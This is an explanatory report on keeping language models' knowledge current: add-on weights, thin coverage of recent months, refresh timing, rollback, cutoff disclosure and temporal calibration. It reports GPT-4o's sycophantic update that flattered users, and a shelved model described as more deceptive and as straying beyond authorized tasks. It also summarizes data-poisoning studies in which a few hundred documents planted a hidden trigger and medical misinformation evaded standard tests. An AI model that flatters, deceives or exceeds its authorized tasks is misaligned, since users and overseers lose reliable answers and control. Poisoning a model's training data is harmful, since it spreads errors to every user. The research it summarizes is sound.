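A simple alternative, stating the new fact in the prompt, scored best in the ripple test. It does not change the weights, is easy to reverse, and lets the model reason from the fact as it would from any other text. It works for a dozen important changes, such as a new head of government, but not for the thousands of small ones that accumulate over a year.

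### Small add-on weights

Continued training can also leave the original weights unchanged and store what the model learns in a small add-on. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an add-on of rank 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. A company could in principle release such an add-on every month and remove it within minutes if it caused problems.

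*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), by Biderman, Portes and colleagues, reports that on programming and mathematics, add-ons learned less than full training but did less damage to the model's other abilities.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used LoRA adapters to teach Llama 3.1 8B new facts. Mixing in facts the model already knew gave the best results, but its scores on other question sets still fell. The model also became less likely to decline to answer, and when the training data overrepresented some names, it started giving those names as answers to other questions.

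A month's news mentions some people, such as a prominent politician, far more than others, so an add-on trained on it could lead every copy to give their names too often. A model that has stopped saying "I don't know" may also search less. The experiment covered one small model, so a large developer may well be able to avoid both effects, but they are worth testing for.

There is some evidence that monthly versions can be combined. In *Time Is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) trained models on text from single months or years. Training on periods close in time changed the weights in similar directions, and averaging the weight changes from two periods produced a model better suited to the time in between. However, these were full-sized changes to fairly small models, and the tests mostly measured how well a model handled text from a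 period, which is easier than recalling what happened in it.

### Why the last months are thin

Even a model trained from scratch learns less about the months just before its cutoff, mainly because people keep writing about events long after they happen. An election produces news reports that night, then analyses, encyclopedia entries, court rulings and, eventually, textbooks.

As an illustration, suppose that half the text anyone will write about an event appears within about eight months, and that the rest follows at a steadily falling rate. Training data that ends one month after the event would contain about 8% of that text. The share would rise to 22% after three months, 39% after six, and 63% after a year. Coverage of breaking news is more concentrated in the first days than this, while text about a change in a technical regulation may take longer to appear.

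The amount of text matters because a model may need hundreds or thousands of different statements of a fact to learn it (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024, *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*). A rule from the final month of the training data may appear on only a dozen pages.

Training data can also contain far more pages with an old fact than with the one that replaced it. If 100 pages a month name the current minister, a minister who served for five years is named in 6,000 pages. A successor who took office two months before the cutoff is named in about 200, or 3% of the total. The model has to learn to rely on those few pages because they are newer. The small models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested mostly failed to do this.

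Data collection adds to the imbalance. The *Dated Data* study found that recent web crawls contain a lot of old text, and that deduplication programs miss near-copies of earlier versions of a page. Deduplication may also directly reduce the amount of recent news, because many early reports of an event are copies of one agency story and may be collapsed into a single document.

Anthropic has had to work around thin coverage of events shortly before a model's cutoff. The system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 put the end of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of January 2025, yet still told the model that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 election. Anthropic did not explain the reminder, but it was presumably meant in part to stop the model from giving an outdated answer about a very common subject.

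Developers can expand thin coverage with synthetic text. Yang, Band and colleagues had a language model rewrite a small set of documents in many forms, each connecting the people and things in the documents differently. Models trained on the rewritten text answered more questions about the originals. But rewriting can also turn a mistake in one report into hundreds of statements that appear to be independent.

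### One update for every user

A refresh fixes some errors and introduces others on the same day. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied questions that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. They argue that users notice these losses even when average performance improves, because they have already learned what they can rely on the model to do. Their training method prevented up to 40% of such losses in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so at least 60% remained.

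The best-known failed update is the one OpenAI made on April 24 and 25, 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The ratings seem a more likely cause than the fresh data, but the episode shows that when a data refresh is combined with other changes, it is hard to tell which one caused a fault, and reversing the update also removes the newer knowledge.

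OpenAI had tested the update, and the results looked good in both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favorable results. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that lasted four or five days reached many people.

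In a milder example from September 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub compares Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Sonnet 5 on factual questions in 41 subjects, without search. Anthropic found that the new model gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones, because it declined less often. It did better than Sonnet 5 on most tests of honesty, but under pressure it was more likely to say something it didn't believe. Any application that relied on Sonnet 5 to admit ignorance therefore became a little less safe when its developer switched to Sonnet 5.5. The newer model was still better overall, and these results don't suggest that Anthropic should have held it back.

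### False text that reaches the weights

False reports that search engines find today can become training data for the next model. Once they are in the model's weights, they no longer come with a link readers can check.

A small amount of training text can change a model's behavior. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025) that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The effect was not diluted in the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and the researchers do not know whether the result extends to larger models or more harmful behavior.

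Planting a false fact is a different task because true pages on the subject counteract it. Even so, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The altered models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

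False text probably takes hold most easily when it concerns recent events, because there are few true pages to outweigh it and fact-checkers have had little time. Suppose that false reports disappear or get a correction after a month on average, at a constant rate. If a developer copies the web on the day of the cutoff, about 63% of the false reports from the preceding month are still uncorrected. If the developer waits two more months and downloads the same pages again, the share falls to about 9%. Waiting also brings in corrections and later coverage. A developer who releases a model only a few weeks after its cutoff has to do without most of these benefits.

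One compromise is to filter the final months of training data more strictly than the rest, for instance by accepting only established news outlets, official sites and reference works. That should keep out most planted pages, but it would also make the model's recent knowledge depend on a few publishers. A mistake by one of them would be more likely to reach every copy, and subjects that none of them cover would be missing.

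### Testing and freshness

Safety testing usually happens after the training data cutoff, so each week of testing makes the model's knowledge a week older at release. The effect of a delay therefore depends on whether it comes before or after the cutoff.

Let L be the time between a model's cutoff and its release, and D the time between refreshes. For a user who always has the latest model, its knowledge is L old at release and L + D old just before the next refresh, with an average age of L + D/2. Adding a week of testing to every refresh raises both L and the average age by a week. If the developer instead delays a single refresh before collecting the data, users keep the old model for longer, but L stays the same, so the new model's knowledge is no older at release.

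When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, the age of the newest Fable model's knowledge dropped from seven months to two.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Users of OpenAI's strongest model therefore stayed on GPT-6 Astra until November 17. They probably missed little fresh knowledge, because GPT-6.2's cutoff is only 18 days later than GPT-6's. If GPT-6.1's cutoff fell between them, users missed at most 18 days of news for about a month. That small loss was worth accepting to avoid a model that, according to the Wall Street Journal, was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

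Anthropic's delay comes earlier in the process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic also extends its data collection by six weeks, the next model's knowledge will be no older at release, but users will have to rely on the current model for six more weeks. Anthropic has separately paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That pause is worse for freshness, because a finished model's knowledge becomes more out of date the longer its release is delayed.

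The same reasoning gives a rough guide to how often a developer should refresh. Suppose each day of age adds s wrong answers a day, and each refresh has a probability g of containing a fault that causes R wrong answers before somebody reverses it. The average number of wrong answers a day from both causes is

s(L + D/2) + gR/D,

which is lowest when D = √(2gR/s).

If a fleet answers a million questions a day and a year of age makes an extra 2% of its answers wrong, s is about 55. If one refresh in 20 also contains a fault that spoils 50,000 answers a day, the best interval is 19 days when the developer finds and reverses the fault in four days, and 95 days when that takes 100 days. Real intervals have to be longer because the formula leaves out the cost of training and testing. The formula also minimizes only the average number of wrong answers, so a developer worried about very bad days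 would refresh less often or test more. Still, the example suggests that developers need to find faults quickly for frequent refreshes to be worthwhile.

### Staged release, rollback and pinned versions

One way to keep a bad refresh from reaching everyone is a staged release, which gives the new model to a small share of users first. This works well for common faults that somebody is measuring. It would have helped less with GPT-4o, because OpenAI did run a small trial and participants liked the new version. A fault that affects one question in 100,000 could also go unnoticed in a short trial.

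Rollback restores the previous weights, so it works only if the developer still has them ready to run. The old model is usually only a few months more out of date, so going back to it for a week does little harm. Actions already taken on the basis of wrong information are harder to reverse, such as when an agent has filed a form using the wrong rule.

Pinning lets customers choose an exact version of a model and keep it when the developer releases another. Customers who had pinned a version of GPT-4o did not get the sycophantic update. Pinning also gives customers time to run their own tests on a new model before switching.

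The drawback is that a pinned copy's knowledge keeps getting older. Anthropic promises in *Claude Fable 5* to keep that model available until at least June 9, 2027, when its knowledge will be 16 months old. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives November 9, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2, whose knowledge will then also be 16 months old. The same will be true of GPT-6 Astra on its earliest retirement date from Amazon's cloud service, as listed in AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. The three figures match because each model came out about four months after its cutoff and has at least a year of guaranteed service.

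Some versions last much longer. In May 2026, Anthropic still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data ends in August 2023. Anyone using it then was relying on knowledge more than two and a half years old.

A pinned model is reasonable when the work doesn't depend on recent facts, such as sorting forms into fixed categories, or when the software supplies the facts. It is a poor choice for answering questions about current rules from memory. The developer of a product that answers such questions could pin the model and add search, so that the choice of weights doesn't determine how old the facts are.

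Customers eventually have to switch models because old ones are retired. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, according to the directory page *OpenAI models*. Customers who wait until the last week will all switch at about the same time, often from a model several versions behind, and will see more answers change at once than if they had taken each refresh as it came.

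## Telling users and models where knowledge ends

A customer who pins a model for a year needs to know how old its knowledge is. Disclosing the cutoff tells them the date the model's knowledge ends but adds no newer facts, so the disclosure's value depends on how people, or the model itself, use that date.

People can find a model's cutoff in documentation, in notices inside a product and in legal filings. Developers can use it to decide which questions need a search, and users to decide which answers to check. The model usually gets the cutoff in its system prompt and can compare it with today's date when deciding whether to search, add a warning or decline to answer.

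Users and the model don't always get the same cutoff date. In July 2025, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on its website as most reliable up to March 2025. The system prompt it had published for Opus 4 in May gave the end of January instead. By October, Anthropic listed January as the limit of the models' reliable knowledge and March as the end of their training data. It had probably confused the two dates on the July page.

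### What developers publish

Anthropic defines a model's *reliable knowledge cutoff* as the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and its *training data cutoff* as the end of the wider range of data used in training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these dates were January 2025 and July 2025. For Sonnet 4.6, they were August 2025 and January 2026. Publishing both is good practice because the last months of training data are usually thin and the reliable date is closer to the effective cutoff.

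Anthropic mixes the two kinds of date on its help page for ordinary users. It says that Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025, which is its reliable date in the developer table, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, which is its training date. A reader would conclude that Sonnet's knowledge is one month newer than Haiku's, but their reliable dates, August and February 2025, are six months apart.

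For newer models, the reliable date is harder to find. In late October 2026, Anthropic listed June 2026 for each of its four current models and referred readers to its Transparency Hub for the reliable and training dates, but the Hub's entries for those models contain neither. The entry for the slightly older Claude Opus 5 gives May 2026 as the end of its most reliable knowledge.

OpenAI gives an exact day for GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, April 30, 2026. The exact date helps in calculating the model's age, but it may suggest that the model's knowledge of April is as complete as its knowledge of the previous year.

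Google's developer page *Gemini models* has listed a "latest update" date next to the knowledge cutoff. For Gemini 3 Pro, the latest update was November 2025 and the knowledge cutoff was January 2025, so a developer who looked only at the update date would have thought the model's knowledge was ten months newer than it was.

Google's documents also show how much a single cutoff date can leave out. The warning about uneven coverage given for Gemini 3.8 Flash had already appeared in August, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). In July, Google DeepMind had listed the same March 2026 cutoff for Gemini 3.6 Flash, on which 3.7 Flash is based, without a warning. The older model probably had the same uneven coverage.

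### What European law adds

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European Union market must by law publish a summary of its training content, using the Commission's template. The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

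*What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a guide from the compliance software company ISMS.online, says developers use the template to report the latest date on which they acquired or collected training data. That should help with models that have no published cutoff, such as 12 of the 35 that Pęzik and colleagues compared.

However, a model's knowledge may become unreliable well before this date. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies the summary to every stage of training, including the later stages that shape behavior. A few thousand example conversations collected shortly before release could therefore set the date, even if the newest web pages in the training data were a year old. The collection date also differs from the date of writing, since a web crawl in March picks up many pages written years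 earlier.

The Commission designed the summary chiefly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It leaves out documents that a model retrieves by searching, unless the model learns from them. Developers have some flexibility where details such as the period of collection are impractical to obtain. If they train a model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially. The date in the summary is best treated as the latest date the model's knowledge could reach.

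### Measuring the effective cutoff

Outsiders can also estimate a model's cutoff by testing it. *Dated Data* did this in 2024 using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N pieces, where the model gives the actual piece i a probability pᵢ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

A low value means that the model predicts the text well. The method compares these values across versions of the same documents from different dates. The date of the version with the lowest value indicates how recent the model's knowledge of that source is. The study estimated a separate effective cutoff for each source, and these cutoffs often differed drastically from the reported one.

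The method works without access to the training data, but it requires the model's word probabilities. Pęzik and colleagues point out that this limits it to open models.

Pęzik and colleagues' own benchmark, LLMLagBench, needs only the model's answers. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week, and rejected any that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as questions about the date of a fixed holiday. The language model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. Its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

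They then put the scores in order of event date and used an algorithm to find sudden drops. In its common form, the algorithm divides the series into segments so as to minimize

Σ (score − average score of its segment)² + β × (number of breaks).

More breaks always improve the fit, so the penalty β makes the algorithm add one only where the average clearly shifts. This table compares the results for several models with the developers' dates and the models' own answers:

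| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
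| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

The last drop comes close to the developer's cutoff date for GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but six or seven months before it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.

Some models also have an earlier, smaller drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have had one main round of training, then a partial update with newer text.

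That may be true of some models, but the dates suggest another explanation. In 11 of the 35 models, from nine companies, the first drop falls on either February 19 or February 26, 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a round of training in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or a source that many developers use may contain less text from then on. If the source is the cause, models from different companies would share the same weak period, and their stated cutoffs would not reveal it.

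The results also depend on how readily a model refuses to answer. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff even if its training data covered them. So if a developer tells the model its cutoff is earlier than it really is, the measured drop in scores could also come too early. The researchers report refusals alongside the scores to help detect this. Lucky guesses and grading mistakes add some noise, but the researchers checked one model and found too few to hide the drop.

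### Models' answers about their own cutoffs

Asking a model for its cutoff is easier than finding the cutoff by testing, but the answer is often wrong. Pęzik and colleagues' comparison included 23 models with a published cutoff. Six gave the same month as the developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier date, in some cases by more than two years.

One reason models misstate their cutoffs may be that they repeat the cutoffs older models gave. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B both gave September 2021, the published cutoff for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Many web pages quote that date, but few pages written before a new model's cutoff can mention the new model.

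Four of the six models that gave the right month were Meta's Llama models. Meta may have put the cutoff date in their prompts or in their later training. A cutoff line in the system prompt is therefore worth including, since without it a model has to guess and usually guesses too early. An early guess is safer than a late one, but it can make a model doubt things it learned correctly or add needless warnings. Every copy without the line will probably make a similar guess.

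### Facts that models know but disclaim

A model with the right cutoff may still misjudge which individual facts it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026. It covers 12 monthly economic series, month-end share prices for 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

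In a backtest, a researcher asks a model to "predict" past events and checks the predictions against what happened. If the outcome was in the model's training data, the test measures recall instead of forecasting ability.

Each fact had four prompts. The first asked for the value, such as inflation in June 2023, and offered a few options. The second asked the model to recall the value and listed each option twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. The third used similar paired options but asked for a prediction. The last added an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the month before.

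To avoid counting easy guesses as knowledge, the researchers dropped numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also gave rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight, because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months. This left 1,340 controlled facts, on which chance accuracy is about 27%.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it disclaimed |
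|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 was right twice as often as it claimed to know the answer, but this overstates how much more it knew than it claimed. It claimed to know 38% of all 2,226 facts, but about 45% of the controlled facts. Some of its correct answers were also guesses. If it guessed at the chance rate whenever it did not know, it knew about 67% of the controlled facts, which is still about 22 percentage points more than it claimed.

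Part of the remaining gap may be justified caution. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the right figure, $55.51. A model that has learned only that the price was around $55 could choose correctly from four options and still be right to deny knowing the price to the cent. In line with this, the gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time, and much narrower for interest rate decisions.

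Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge ended. They put the boundary at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above

T = C + ½(B − C),

where C is chance accuracy and B is the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. They estimated when the model stopped claiming knowledge in a similar way.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Model's own answer | Developer's date |
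|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 did well on the point that matters most for staleness, because its claims to knowledge ended in the same quarter as its knowledge and it disclaimed nearly every controlled fact from later periods. Llama did worse. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for seven more quarters and claimed to know 22% of the controlled facts from after its boundary. These claims followed the developer's date more closely than what the model could answer. If that pattern is general, a cutoff line that gives too late a date could make every copy more likely to make confident claims about a period it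 has little knowledge of.

Llama's boundary also depends on the subject. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, its last drop came in September 2023, more than two years later than on financial figures. GPT-4o's boundary also came earlier on financial figures. Exact monthly numbers probably appear on fewer pages than major news stories, so models may learn them less well. The two studies also place the boundary by different rules. Neither date is the single effective cutoff of Llama 3.3, and a developer should test a model on the kind of fact its product needs.

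Telling the models to answer as of a past date mainly changed how often the models claimed prior knowledge. GPT-5 claimed it in 39% of its ordinary predictions and 1% of those made under the instruction, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's rate of claims fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy, but DeepSeek's rose from 37% to 46%. Denying later knowledge was partly compliance, since the models had been told to answer as they would have on that date. But the instruction did not stop them from using what they knew, so a backtest that relied on it would count many remembered outcomes as successful forecasts.

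Qian and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. It covers one country and three kinds of financial fact, and models may behave differently when they describe their knowledge in their own words. The controls remove the simplest kind of guessing, but a model could still extrapolate a trend. The researchers ran each prompt only once, through an outside service where a model's version can change. The estimated boundaries also depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six, although Llama's stayed at six or seven.

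### One date in many products

Published cutoff dates spread widely. Amazon, for example, repeats OpenAI's April 30 date for GPT-6 Astra in its own cloud documentation. Developers may then copy such dates into system prompts, search rules and notices to users. If a date is wrong, products from unrelated companies will share the error, as will every copy of the model running in them.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.3 to answer financial questions and has it search only for events after December 2023, its stated cutoff. By FinDendro's estimate, the model would rely on memory for ten quarters it hardly knows. Asking a second copy wouldn't help, because it would follow the same rule. Like a frozen date line, the mistake would also raise the error rate every day without a visible jump.

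A stated cutoff that is too late does less harm in a backtest. Qian and colleagues call the developers' dates generally conservative, because a researcher who tests only on later events avoids facts that the model has memorized. An early date would be better for a developer who relies on the model for current facts, because without searching, the model may be wrong about the months between its real cutoff and a later stated one.

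Developers who use a model can protect themselves by treating its published cutoff date as a limit and having it search for information about anything from several months before that date onward. A six-month margin would cover the interval Anthropic gave for Sonnet 4.5, but not Llama's gap on financial figures. It would also cause some unnecessary searches. Model developers could help more by publishing separate dates for major subjects and keeping them in one place that other documents draw on, so that a single correction updates every document.

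A margin helps only when the question has a recognizable date, and the question about lead levels has none. Even with a correct cutoff line, the model has to recognize that the lead limit could have changed.

### The same warning on every answer

Many products could show a notice that answers may be out of date. Neither Pęzik and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested users, so their results can't show whether people notice such a warning or check more answers because of it. Finding out would require an experiment in which only some users see the notice and researchers record what both groups check.

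A general notice may work poorly. If 2% of a fleet's answers are stale and every answer carries the notice, only one warning in 50 points to a real problem. Someone who checks every answer will find nothing wrong most of the time and may soon stop checking. Others may distrust a sound answer about medieval history because the model's knowledge ends in June.

Now suppose the product warns on only 10% of answers but catches 80% of the stale ones. It then gives 100,000 warnings a day, of which 16,000, or about one in six, are useful. Users have more reason to act on these warnings. The remaining 4,000 stale answers would have no warning, and users might trust them more for that reason. If the model decides which answers get warnings, its copies will probably miss many of the same stale answers.

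A cutoff disclosure is more useful when it identifies what may be out of date and how to check it, as in "This limit may have changed since June 2026; check the agency's current page." If the disclosure is only "Knowledge ends in June 2026," the user has to work out what that means for the answer.

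## Training models to be rightly uncertain about the present

To put warnings on the right answers, a model must estimate which ones are likely to be out of date. This requires estimating how much time has passed since its cutoff and how quickly each kind of fact changes. Training for temporal calibration tries to improve both estimates. It adds no newer facts to the weights, but it could help every copy decide when to search, add a warning or answer from memory.

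### Estimating the date without a date line

Suppose a developer releases a model 8 months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the next 18 months. The time since cutoff then runs from 8 to 26 months, with a mean of 17. If the model uses its cutoff as the current date, its date is always too early, by 17 months on average. Adding 17 months to the cutoff reduces the average error to 4.5 months.

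If the cutoff in this example is the end of January 2026, the model is used for 3 months in 2026, 12 in 2027 and 3 in 2028. With no other clue, it should therefore say that the year is probably 2027, with about 67% confidence, even though none of its training text dates from 2027.

The gap between cutoff and use is shorter for some current models. Claude Fable 5 came out about four months after its cutoff and is guaranteed at least a year of service. If people used it evenly until its earliest retirement date, the mean gap would be about ten months. A developer can get a better estimate from the usage records of its earlier models.

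The small models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied did not allow for the time since their training data ended. During instruction training, OLMo 2 1B learned to give 2023, the year its data ended, and the average probability it put on its answer rose from 6% to 60%. When the researchers removed every training example that contained a year, the model still gave a single year for all the prompts, 2021, but with a probability of only 19%. Instruction training seems to make a model settle on one year, and the years in the examples help determine which one. A developer could probably teach a better default by including examples in which the prompt has no date and the answer allows for the time since cutoff.

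A good default also helps a model use clues about the date. If a model expects a gap of 8 to 26 months after its cutoff, a log file dated 20 months after the cutoff fits that expectation and, if genuine, narrows the range to 20 to 26 months. A model that expects no gap has to find another explanation for the date. In the Google forum thread *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user describes showing a model a picture of a log from 2026. The model assumed the year was about 2024 and treated the date as a bug.

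Models can also misread dates that leave out the year. Most people would take "December" to mean the most recent one. But the forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to that question when told to use a single word. GPT-4.1 also said that mammoths were still alive in December. The post reports similar answers from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while GPT-5 was more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?".

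One explanation in the post is that training text often has no date attached. People who read "in June" on a new web page knew which June the writer meant, but a model later trained on that page may not. The author also suspects that training rewards guessing. Because the questions call for one-word answers, the model has little room to ask for clarification, so the results probably overstate the problem in ordinary conversation. Some readers could not reproduce the answers in the Claude app, where the prompt includes the date.

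Anthropic's published guidance to its models starts from that supplied date. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic instructs the model to answer questions about who currently holds an office with its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point to web search. The model should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its cutoff that it cannot check. If it has no real basis for a name or figure, it should say that it doesn't know. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 most of the same instructions, with a cutoff one month earlier.

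OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has a more general rule that lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from errors. A developer who uses Claude through the API without writing instructions like Anthropic's depends on whatever behavior the model learned in training.

### How long facts stay true

Even a model with the exact date has to estimate which of its facts still hold. A simple approach assumes that a fact of a given kind has the same chance of changing each month. If such facts last L years on average, the probability that one still holds t years after the cutoff is

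exp(−t/L).

A fact with a mean life of 4 years has a probability of about 0.70 of still holding after 17 months. The table shows how much the result depends on the mean life:

| Mean life | After 8 months | After 17 months | After 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 4 years | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 10 years | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 years | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The price of a phone plan might belong in the top row, the head of a company in the second and the name of a country in the last. To get its confidence that an answer is still right, the model multiplies this probability by its confidence that the answer was right at the cutoff.

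A model without a date line can average over the possible dates. In the example with use from 8 to 26 months after the cutoff, a fact with a mean life of 4 years has an average probability of 0.71 of still being true, almost the same as at 17 months. Not knowing the exact date therefore barely affects the long-run average, provided the model's date estimate is centered correctly.

The formula suits changes that can come at any time, such as resignations, but works badly for changes on a fixed schedule. The host of the most recent Summer Olympics stays the same for about four years and then changes with near certainty. For facts like this, a model should use the calendar, which again requires knowing the current date.

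### When to answer, warn or search

These probabilities become a rule once somebody decides how bad each outcome is. Count the harm of a wrong answer without a warning as 1. Suppose that a warning costs 0.05 in the user's time and trust but halves the harm if the answer is wrong, and that a search costs 0.2 and always finds the right answer. If p is the probability that the stored answer is right, the expected costs are:

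| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 1 − p | p is above 0.9 |
| Answer with a warning | 0.05 + 0.5(1 − p) | p is between 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Search | 0.2 | p is below 0.7 |

Under this rule, if a fact's mean life is 4 years, a model that was sure of it at the cutoff would start adding a warning after 5 months and start searching after 17 months. If the mean life is 1 year, the model would start searching after just over 4 months.

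The thresholds should change with the stakes. If a wrong answer is four times as harmful, the inconvenience of a warning or a search matters a quarter as much by comparison, so the model should warn below 0.975 and search below 0.925. If workplace safety limits last 20 years on average, a model with the ordinary thresholds would state the old lead limit without warning for about two years, whereas the stricter thresholds would make it warn after 6 months and search after 19 months.

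That is an improvement, but a survival estimate helps little with rules that rarely change. The model has evidence that such limits are occasionally replaced, but none that this particular one was. For dangerous subjects, it may be simpler for the model to search every time.

### Predicting the life of a fact

Estimating how long each fact will last goes back at least to Zhang and Choi (2023). Their paper, *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, tested question-answering systems trained on 2018 answers against the correct answers for 2021. Of the 322 questions, which came from real search queries, 157 had answers that changed in those three years. By the survival formula, this corresponds to a mean life of about four and a half years per answer.

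One system, based on the language model T5, was right 36.0% of the time when judged against the 2018 answers and 17.4% when judged against the 2021 ones. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.265, because it had no information that its answers were out of date.

Zhang and Choi trained a small language model to sort facts into 13 classes by how long they were likely to last. They trained it on facts with start dates from the database Wikidata and on news phrases such as "a new 12 month contract". They then multiplied T5's confidence in each answer by the predicted probability that the fact would last at least three years. This reduced the gap to 0.131, close to the 0.116 they got by using the answer key to set confidence to zero for every fact that had changed.

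Most of that gain did not require knowing which facts change quickly. Lowering T5's confidence by the same amount on every question cut the gap to 0.180, almost two thirds of the full improvement. For a second system, which looked up answers in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the uniform reduction achieved nearly nine tenths of the full improvement. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit just by teaching a model that time has passed.

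Separate estimates for each fact can matter more when a system has to choose which answers to show. For the Wikipedia system, Zhang and Choi set a confidence threshold that gave 55% accuracy on the 2018 answers. The same threshold gave 22% accuracy on the 2021 answers. Lowering confidence uniformly raised accuracy only to 26%, while using the predicted durations raised it to 44%. Using predicted durations had no such advantage with T5, so the result may not be general.

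They also used the predictions to decide when to search. T5 answered from memory if the predicted chance that the fact had changed was below 50%. Otherwise, a second system looked it up in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. This combination searched on 46% of the questions and got 20.5% right, compared with 17.4% for never searching and 19.6% for always searching. The accuracies are low because the systems are old. The lead over always searching is only about three of the 322 questions, but the combination achieved it with fewer than half the searches.

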